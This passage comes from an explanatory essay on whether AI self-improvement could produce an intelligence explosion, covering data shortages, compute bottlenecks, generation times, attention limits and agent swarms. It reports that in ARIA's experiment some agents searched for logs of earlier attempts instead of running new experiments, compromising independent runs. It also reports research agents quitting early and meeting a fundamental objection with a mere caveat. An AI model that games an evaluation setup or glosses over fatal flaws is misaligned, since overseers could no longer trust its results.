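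For example, suppose a model solves each problem of a certain type on 5% of its attempts. If it tries 1,000 such problems 100 times each, it will find at least one correct solution to about 994 of them. A checker picks out the correct solutions, and training on them makes the model more likely to succeed next time, which may let it solve harder problems. This process uses no new observations of the world. It stalls when the model almost never succeeds, since a success rate of one in a million would require about a million attempts for each solution. It also depends on a reliable checker, because if the checker accepted wrong solutions, the model would learn to repeat its mistakes.

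Simulated environments extend the same idea to tasks with many steps. Transformer compares them to video games in which a model takes actions, receives rewards and can play again billions of times. AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours of training. The rules of chess, like those of Go, describe the game completely. But nobody has a complete description of a hospital or a construction site, and a model trained in a simulation of one also learns the simulation's errors.

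Many real tasks also take a long time to produce results. A program can check a proof in a second, but a company has to wait ten years to learn whether its ten-year strategy succeeded. Trying a thousand strategies at once would produce more information, but no one could use the results to design better ones until the ten years were over.

### The case that data will slow self-improving AI

In 2026 these questions entered the debate over whether using AI to automate AI research could cause an intelligence explosion within a year. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow such an explosion. AI research requires skills that people learn from experience, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's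 heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done.

Reed considers what would happen if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip-maker, wore a camera, narrated their work and answered an AI's questions. He thinks the AI would need months of recordings, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and researchers would then have to work out how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years. His estimate is based on judgement about how projects go rather than measurement, but the steps he lists are plausible.

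Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. He says a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. For example, one of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Building the tasks requires experts in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre warns that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop", though he allows that this may change. He has seen the problem firsthand, but he also sells these environments, which may give him a reason to stress how hard they are to build.

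Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects AI to overcome the shortage of data by learning more from each example. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has also had more than 15 years of practice at seeing and moving, but people still show that learning from far less data is possible. Davidson thinks an AI that could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery from digital environments would probably have found a general way of learning. He expects it would then need only a small amount of human data for work in the physical world.

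Reed answers that even an extremely efficient learner can't learn from data that don't exist. The data processing inequality supports him where the missing knowledge is a long list of particular facts, such as the quirks of every machine in a chip factory. It supports him less on research judgement, which a machine might acquire by running many small AI experiments of its own if it had enough computing power.

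Spending may also increase the supply of data. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen within two years to billions of dollars a year, and by some guesses they use around 20% of their computing power to generate data. "The market economy will find a way," Davidson says. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which more capable AI raises economic output, a larger economy generates more data, and the data make AI more capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% more data raises capability by 0.3%, and 1% more capability raises output by 0.5%. If data grow in step with output, as they assume, this loop contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 towards the total of 1 that self-sustaining acceleration requires, and other loops would have to contribute the remaining 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues also expect loops that run through the whole economy to be slower than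 loops inside AI research.

AI systems might also gather their own data by running experiments. Sceptics doubt that they can discover anything this way beyond simple variations on rules they have already seen. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, set out to test this with fictitious instruments and a simulator that follows hidden rules. An AI agent chooses experiments, reads the results and infers the rules, and each model gets 50 attempts in each configuration. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. ARIA notes that this was not irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent.

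Finzi and colleagues found a small example of a model learning a skill that the program generating its data did not need. They produced sequences of symbols from tables of probabilities and gave the model each table with some columns missing. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself. This counts against the idea that training on data can only reproduce the process that generated the data. But neither this experiment nor ARIA's simulator involves waiting for a cell to divide or a crystal to grow, so they test how well an AI infers, not how quickly it could collect observations from the world.

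A shortage of data could also affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly improves at mathematics, algorithm design and other tasks that are easy to check, while abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind for lack of data. The loop could still continue, because designing better algorithms might not require those wider abilities. Reed disagrees, because he thinks AI research itself requires many skills that can only be learned through experience.

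Even within AI research, some ideas cost more to test than others. A company can quickly measure whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but testing a new basic design is much more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making finished models faster. If continued progress requires new designs, the easily checked improvements could speed up growth for a while, but it would then slow as researchers waited for the results of larger experiments.

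## How computing power, experiments and time limit learning

AI researchers with plenty of data and ideas may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Their progress then depends on how much computing power they have and how long each experiment takes. These limits matter most for the loop Good imagined, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

Suppose a company's AI systems take over all its software work, including training methods, model designs and code. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for still better software. Economists who model this loop usually hold the number of chips fixed, because new factories take years to build.

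### Jones's law when AI does the research

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β), A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. β is above 0 when ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, technology that grows by 10% a year at first will grow by about 7% a year once it has doubled.

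As before, r = 1 + λ − β when AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each doubling of A, the efficiency of AI software, doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

The table shows how much this matters when λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

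| β | r | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 19 months | 23 months |
| 0.8 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 56 months | 23 years |

A one-time purchase of more chips would shorten all these times but leave r the same. Forethought also points out that this equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not really in intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer.

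Many papers use the letter r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The ratio and the growth exponent both pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they can differ. In the top row of the table, for example, the growth exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 2.

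### Estimates of the returns to research

Research has become harder in many fields. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2020 finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research to keep growing steadily. This shows that β is above 0, but the loop can still accelerate if λ is larger than β.

Keeping up the pace of improvement in chips has taken more and more research. Even so, each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). The inputs include equipment as well as researchers' work, so the returns to the work alone would be lower.

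The estimates for AI software are much closer to 1. Davidson and colleagues cite a range from Epoch AI (Ege Erdil and colleagues, 2024) and an estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns from running AI more efficiently.

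| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, several areas of AI | – | 0.8 to 3.5 |
| Davidson and Houlden, AI software | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The central values in the table are all above 1, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But every range includes values below 1, where the loop would slow down. Of the three fields Ho and Whitfill studied, only language models had a 90% interval entirely above 1.

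The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers in each field. That misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from work in computer vision. Effort in the wider research world has probably grown more slowly than in AI companies. If so, measures that cover only the companies overstate how fast effort grew and make the returns look too low.

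Estimates may also be biased in the other direction. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, and some software improvements only help much when computing power is plentiful. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that came from more chips. The averages they take from Ho and Whitfill are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Jones's model assumes that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. The higher average suggests that something other than the counted effort contributed to the progress.

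Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. They estimate that software efficiency has recently tripled every year, while OpenAI's computing spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third. On these figures, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, so the returns to research effort were about 0.96.

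### Amdahl's law

Jones's equation treats research as a single activity. In practice it involves many tasks, and AI may speed up some of them far more than others. Computer scientists have a simple rule for this, Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for coding and analysis and one for a training run. If AI makes the coding and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes a week, so the greatest possible speed-up is tenfold.

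| Speed-up of the automated part | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Once AI is ten times as fast as people at 90% of the work, making it another hundred times faster doesn't even double the overall speed. Automating more of the remaining 10% helps much more.

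Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, but researchers can often change the mix. With unlimited time for analysis, for example, they might be able to use a shorter training run. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, more of one input can't make up for less of another, while above 1 either input can replace the other.

Tadepalli uses σ to generalise the ceiling. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can increase research output by a factor of at most

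(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With h at 10% and σ at 0, this gives Amdahl's factor of 10. Increasing σ to 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, gives about 370, so even limited flexibility can raise the ceiling a great deal.

The ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress that Jones's equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done per unit of computing power. Without this distinction, the model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

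Even if AI becomes more efficient, people will hold up the work if there are tasks that only they can do. If AI learns those tasks too but becomes no more efficient, computing power becomes the limit, because the same chips have to be spread across more work. For example, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 1,000 more could at best double its research output, even if AI could do every task.

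Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. Growth accelerated in 49% of simulations that allowed for uncertainty. The share was 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. But the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so the 49% doesn't account for a shortage of computing power for their experiments or for training new models.

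### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI companies could soon have far more automated researchers than they can supply with experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests, AI models have used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (plausibly between two million and 200 million), while leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

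Twenty million researchers would have many ideas to test, but only the same chips as before to test them on. They might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But they might also find that some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and that they can only discover this with tests that use a lot of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each possibility means for the loop when computing power is fixed. Here, σ measures how easily researchers' thinking can replace the computing power used for experiments.

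| How research works | When growth accelerates |
|---|---|
| Thinking can replace experiments (σ above 1) | λ/β is above 1 |
| Thinking can partly replace them (σ equal to 1) | λ/β is above 3, if computing power has two-thirds of the weight |
| Research needs both (σ below 1) | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle row, researchers' work gets only a third of the weight, so doubling the number of researchers increases research effort by just 26%. Ho and Whitfill note that this would cut all their estimates of the returns to a third, leaving them below 1. The condition in the last row is even harder to meet, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. A constant staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

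One estimate of σ comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If they bought much more computing power per employee, that would suggest computing power can substitute for researchers. The 27 observations, each for one company in one year, gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be possible.

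Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the largest current models, instead of raw computing power. These experiments had become more expensive even though computing power had become cheaper, because the largest models had grown so fast. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models to test their ideas or only raw computing power.

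The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research computing power, so they relied on a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. In effect, this fixes the number of large experiments that each company could run, which is the quantity the second version is meant to study. Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to experiments, so the true ratio may be quite different.

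Growth also depends on whether better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If new software halves the computing power needed for both an experiment and an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many of each. Growth can then accelerate when λ is greater than β, even if thinking can't replace experiments. But if researchers have to test ideas on ever more capable models, the computing power a useful experiment needs may not fall. Chan and colleagues conclude that the question is open, but note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones.

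Software progress could also become very rapid before a shortage of computing power stopped it accelerating. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so research needs both computing power and researchers. Under this formula, chips would limit software progress to about 30 times its current speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. At that speed, a year's progress at the current rate would take 12 days.

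Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to get better evidence. For example, a company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much those researchers improve its software. It could also test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. Testing this on the largest models would require enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have.

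### How long each generation takes

Some work takes time even when researchers and chips are plentiful. Jones's equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish and make some discoveries one after another.

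A calculation by Chan and colleagues shows how quickly this becomes a problem. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months and use the average values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

If the pattern continued, the tenth doubling would take about 12 days, and efficiency would become infinite less than two months after the ninth. But training a leading model can take three months or more. A single training run might produce several doublings, and companies can improve a finished model in much less time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help.

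Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's study of the dynamics of intelligence explosions, shows exactly what infinite growth would require. His starting point is Solomonoff's example from 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the times add up to

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

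Infinitely many generations therefore fit into four years, but only because the generation time shrinks fast enough. The table compares Solomonoff's case with one in which the generation time stays constant and one in which it shrinks more slowly, to two years divided by the generation number.

| Generations | Always 2 years | 2 years ÷ generation number | Halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
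| 3 | 6 years | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 5.9 years | just under 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 15 years | just under 4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 million years | 29 years | just under 4 years |

In the third column, the generation times approach zero, but their total still grows without limit. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even extremely large improvements can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

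This result differs from the growth equation's because in the equation every tiny improvement takes effect immediately. Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. Under the continuous equation, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements instead arrive in steps, one per unit of time, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It never becomes infinite, but if each step took three months, it would grow by a factor of more than three million in 15 months.

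A minimum generation time therefore prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but still allows it to be faster than exponential. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than the continuous equations suggest, because developers are highly unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether a process would reach infinity, since its later behaviour might differ. He recommends tracking generation times directly, and suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them.

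### From human speed to a plateau

Ord considers it plausible that each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage while the time per generation falls to a minimum. Growth would then go through his sequence of phases, which starts with exponential growth at human speed and ends with a plateau.

An example with invented numbers shows how much each phase might contribute. Suppose each generation doubles capability, and capability can grow at most a trillionfold, or about 40 doublings. The first two doublings take human researchers a year each. AI then makes each generation 25% shorter than the last, until a generation takes one month, the minimum.

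The faster-than-exponential phase lasts eight generations, or about two years and eight months, and multiplies capability by 256. About 30 doublings remain. At one a month, they would take two and a half years, or somewhat longer if growth slowed near the ceiling. Most of the growth would happen while the growth rate was constant, after AI had shortened each generation as far as it could.

### How far away the physical limits are

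Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each part of AI development can improve before it reaches physical limits. They consider three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds and runs the factories that make more chips. They express the gains as effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were additional chips.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone accelerates | Room for improvement |
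|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months to train a new model | about 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | months to adapt factories and print chips | about 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 10^5 |

They describe these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The loops with the most potential to accelerate also have the longest delays. Better software might therefore bring a burst of progress that fades after a thousandfold gain. Better chips and more factories could later start another burst, which would begin slowly.

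The software figure assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts takes 10^29 calculations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would make training 100,000 times as efficient. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could then become another ten million times as efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a range of 10^6-fold to 10^16-fold for the gains that remain after AI has automated AI research.

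The limits for chips have a firmer basis in physics. The current approach to making chips could improve about a hundredfold. A millionfold improvement would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the least energy an irreversible computation can use. Chip production could grow about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold with all the Sun's energy.

Growth could in theory be extremely fast for part of this distance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective computing power might eventually double every day, about 100 times the recent pace. They point out that a fruit fly population, brains included, can double in about a day. The comparison is loose because a fly's brain can't run whatever software an engineer gives it.

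These factors look smaller when expressed as years of progress or jumps in capability. Effective computing power for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought's range for software equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Davidson and colleagues count each thousandfold increase as one jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relation held, a trillionfold improvement in software would bring four such jumps, and using all three loops and the whole output of the Sun would bring about 11.

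## How attention limits the use of knowledge

A researcher with plenty of data, chips and time still has to decide what to look at next. Attention here means the limited capacity to select what to examine. It differs from computing power, which determines how much a learner can examine in total. A company that doubles its chips might run 2,000 experiments a month instead of 1,000, but if 50,000 are possible, its progress still depends on which 2,000 it picks. (Engineers also use the word "attention" for a component of language models that weighs the words in a text against one another, which is a different thing.)

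Herbert Simon wrote in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). A courier who gets five traffic alerts each morning can read them all. If she gets 500, she either reads for hours or risks missing the one about a bridge on her route. Organisations have the same difficulty. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes how control systems, communication and incentives steer what a company's staff notice, and therefore what the company learns.

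### More combinations than anyone can examine

The more ideas someone knows, the more combinations there are to examine, and examining them takes attention. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to breed better varieties. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 ideas make about 50 million. Someone with ten times as many ideas therefore has to examine about a hundred times as many pairs, or get better at choosing which ones to examine.

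Suppose a field starts with 100 ideas and 1% of all pairs yield a useful new idea. The table compares researchers who examine every new pair each year with researchers who can examine at most 10,000 pairs a year.

| Year | New pairs that year | Ideas, with no limit on examination | Ideas, with a limit of 10,000 pairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,950 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 6,225 | 212 | 212 |
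| 3 | 11,191 | 324 | 312 |
| 5 | 142,050 | 2,044 | 512 |
| 7 | 218 million | 2.2 million | 712 |

(The second column counts the pairs in the field with no limit.) Without a limit, the yearly percentage gain eventually rises without end, so the stock outgrows any exponential. With the limit, growth becomes linear in year 3, although the backlog of promising pairs grows every year. *Recombinant Growth* concludes more generally that the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than the ability to generate them. If the number of pairs people can examine grows by 5% a year, the yearly output of new ideas also grows by 5%, and knowledge eventually grows exponentially at that rate.

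Better selection helps a great deal, but growth still becomes linear. Researchers who never wasted time on a useless pair could follow the unlimited path until year 5. After that, they would add 10,000 ideas a year, a hundred times faster than before.

Counting ideas may also exaggerate the value of extra combinations, since people mostly use the best ones. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021) connects Weitzman's combinations to how rare very good ideas are. If each equal step up in quality makes an idea rarer by the same factor, the best of 499,500 pairs is about 13.7 times as good as the average pair, and the best of 50 million is about 18.3 times as good. Examining a hundred times as many pairs would then improve the best result by only about a third.

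People also have to learn old ideas before they can combine them. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, newcomers spend longer in training, or they specialise more narrowly and work in teams. Longer training leaves less time to contribute. Someone with 40 working years has 35 left after five years of training, but only 30 after ten. Specialising avoids this loss of time but makes combinations across specialities harder to see. If ten specialists divide 10,000 ideas equally between them, only about 10% of the 50 million pairs fall within one person's speciality, and nobody knows both ideas in any of the other pairs.

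AI models avoid much of this burden because a developer trains a model once and every copy starts with everything it learned. A single model may know both halves of nearly every pair in the published literature. But it still has to bring the two halves together while working on a problem, and it can use only a limited amount of information at once.

### What a model can keep in view

A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own work so far. Suppose a window holds 100 research papers and the field has published 10,000. The model can read every paper once by filling the window 100 times. To see every pair of papers side by side, it has to fill the window at least 10,100 times and read each paper about a hundred times. More computing power would allow the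 extra reading, but a good guess about which papers belong together would make most of it unnecessary.

Models can also use information less well as their context window fills. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes two known weaknesses. As a text gets longer, models find it harder to separate relevant information from noise, which researchers call context rot, and they tend to overlook facts in the middle. The Stanford researchers corrupted the text that models had to reason about. When the text was heavily corrupted, teams of agents that divided up the work did better than a single agent, because dividing it helped them pick out what mattered. When the text was clean and computing power was equal, the single agent was almost always at least as good.

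*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) found something similar in a test where agents planned routes for robots. On one floor, a single agent and a team took about the same time in the typical run. When the researchers added a second floor, the single agent had to consider both floors in one prompt and struggled with the size of the task, while the team's time grew less. Part of the team's advantage came from searching both floors at the same time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a crowded context window.

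Long projects don't fit in a single context window. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) explains that systems for such work have to keep information available beyond one window and, ideally, accumulate experience across tasks. One common solution is compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of the work with a summary. The agent has to look up whatever the summary leaves out or do without it. Compaction therefore also involves selection, and the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need later.

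### Two research projects with money left over

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of how well AI agents direct their own attention. The study used the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, got six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

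Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the agents had done all the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Both authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and close to their own early ideas.

The problems began when the agents chose among those hypotheses. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within about ten hours, based on small tests with invented or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It never returned to the question, though it had more than 100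 hours left.

Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. One declared its paper finished with seven hours left, just after an AI reviewer had rejected it again. The agents asked for reviews throughout, and these identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews mixed serious faults with many trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. When an objection undermined the whole study, they responded by adding a caveat.

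The evidence suggests that the agents failed because of poor judgement, not a shortage of resources. They still had money, time and a list of what was wrong, and the experts objected mainly to their choice of data and experiments and to their reasoning. The argument is weaker for a repeat of the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that trying out hypotheses, so it had little left to properly test the one it chose. A larger budget would have helped this agent, but so would spending the same budget differently.

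Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors also had months and far more computing power. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards its negative result. Several of the researchers were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, but twelve of the project's contributors, asked beforehand, gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

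### Whether many copies can replace good judgement

One reply is that a company doesn't need a single agent with good judgement if it can run thousands of copies. Some would stop too early or choose badly, but others would find something useful. This works as long as someone can pick out the successes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe the gain with a simple model. If the scores of independent attempts follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, then

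expected best of N attempts = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N grows very slowly with N. The middle column of the table shows a_N, which assumes a perfect judge. The last column uses a judge about as reliable as a conference reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues report that roughly half the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective. If the other half reflects real quality, scores and quality correlate at about 0.7, and the gain shrinks by that factor.

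| Independent attempts | Gain over the average attempt, perfect judge | Gain, judge like a conference reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.09σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 2.29σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 2.72σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ | 3.44σ |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. With the less reliable judge, it takes about 3,000 attempts to match what a perfect judge gets from 100. If an expert needs two days to assess each paper, assessing all 3,000 takes 6,000 days. Extra copies therefore move the shortage of attention from the agents who do the research to whoever assesses it. If nobody can tell good attempts from bad, making more attempts doesn't help at all.

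Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of judging by using 12 tasks that a program can score, from speeding up code to writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours. The benefit of adding independent copies levelled off quickly, with 50 agents achieving 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 achieved. Agents that shared notes on a forum did better. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 55 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.

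But making a single team larger eventually stopped helping. On all four tasks used to test this, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Large groups tend to settle on one solution and stop looking for others, much as the research agents did on their own. Groups can also split into camps. Bug.hr's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports on a game in which each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of sixteen did best, and in larger groups the members of each camp confirmed one another's guesses.

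### Naam's case against swarms

The writer Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that using large numbers of agents increases speed but adds little intelligence. He ranks diminishing returns by severity. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents. Logarithmic returns are worse, and in the worst cases each tenfold increase in agents adds less output than the last. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to these last two patterns. Such returns are too weak to produce an intelligence explosion if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before.

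Much of the recent evidence supports his view of large swarms. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Anthropic found that most of the benefit for Claude Opus 5.5 came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 agents was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up with more time.

Results are more mixed in studies that compare smaller teams with a single agent. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same number of calls to a model on 134 simulated household tasks. The team's success rate was 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and a team given two to three times as much computing power only tied with the single agent. *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that agent teams gained an average of 12.5 percentage points on long programming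 tasks, across three models. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a lead agent that could hire up to eight specialists did worse than a single agent when both had three minutes for research, probably because it spent the time on planning, but did better when both had 5, 10 or 20 minutes. The comparison held time equal but not computing power, so the team may have done better simply because the specialists did more work.

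The length of the task explains some of this disagreement. A short problem fits in one agent's context window, and a team wastes effort passing information around. On a long problem, agents can divide up the material and build on one another's findings. Understanding AI reports that researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found teams most useful on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. Only a team finished one of the tasks, even though the single agents had ample time and resources. This result and the proof in Wang and colleagues' tests count against the view that teams merely reach the same results sooner. They don't show that adding agents keeps helping, since the gains came from fairly small teams.

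Naam's argument also depends on whether the agents work on one problem or many. The table above describes many attempts at one problem, where returns fall fastest. Agents working on different problems in a research field don't have to compete to produce the single best answer. Toby Ord estimates that swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol have a λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, of 0.5 to 0.7, about the same as human teams. At 0.6, 10,000 agents would do as much as 250 who never duplicated any work. This is a large loss, but returns diminish much more slowly than they would with a logarithm. Even this result requires someone to find thousands of separate questions worth asking.

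### Persistence in mathematics

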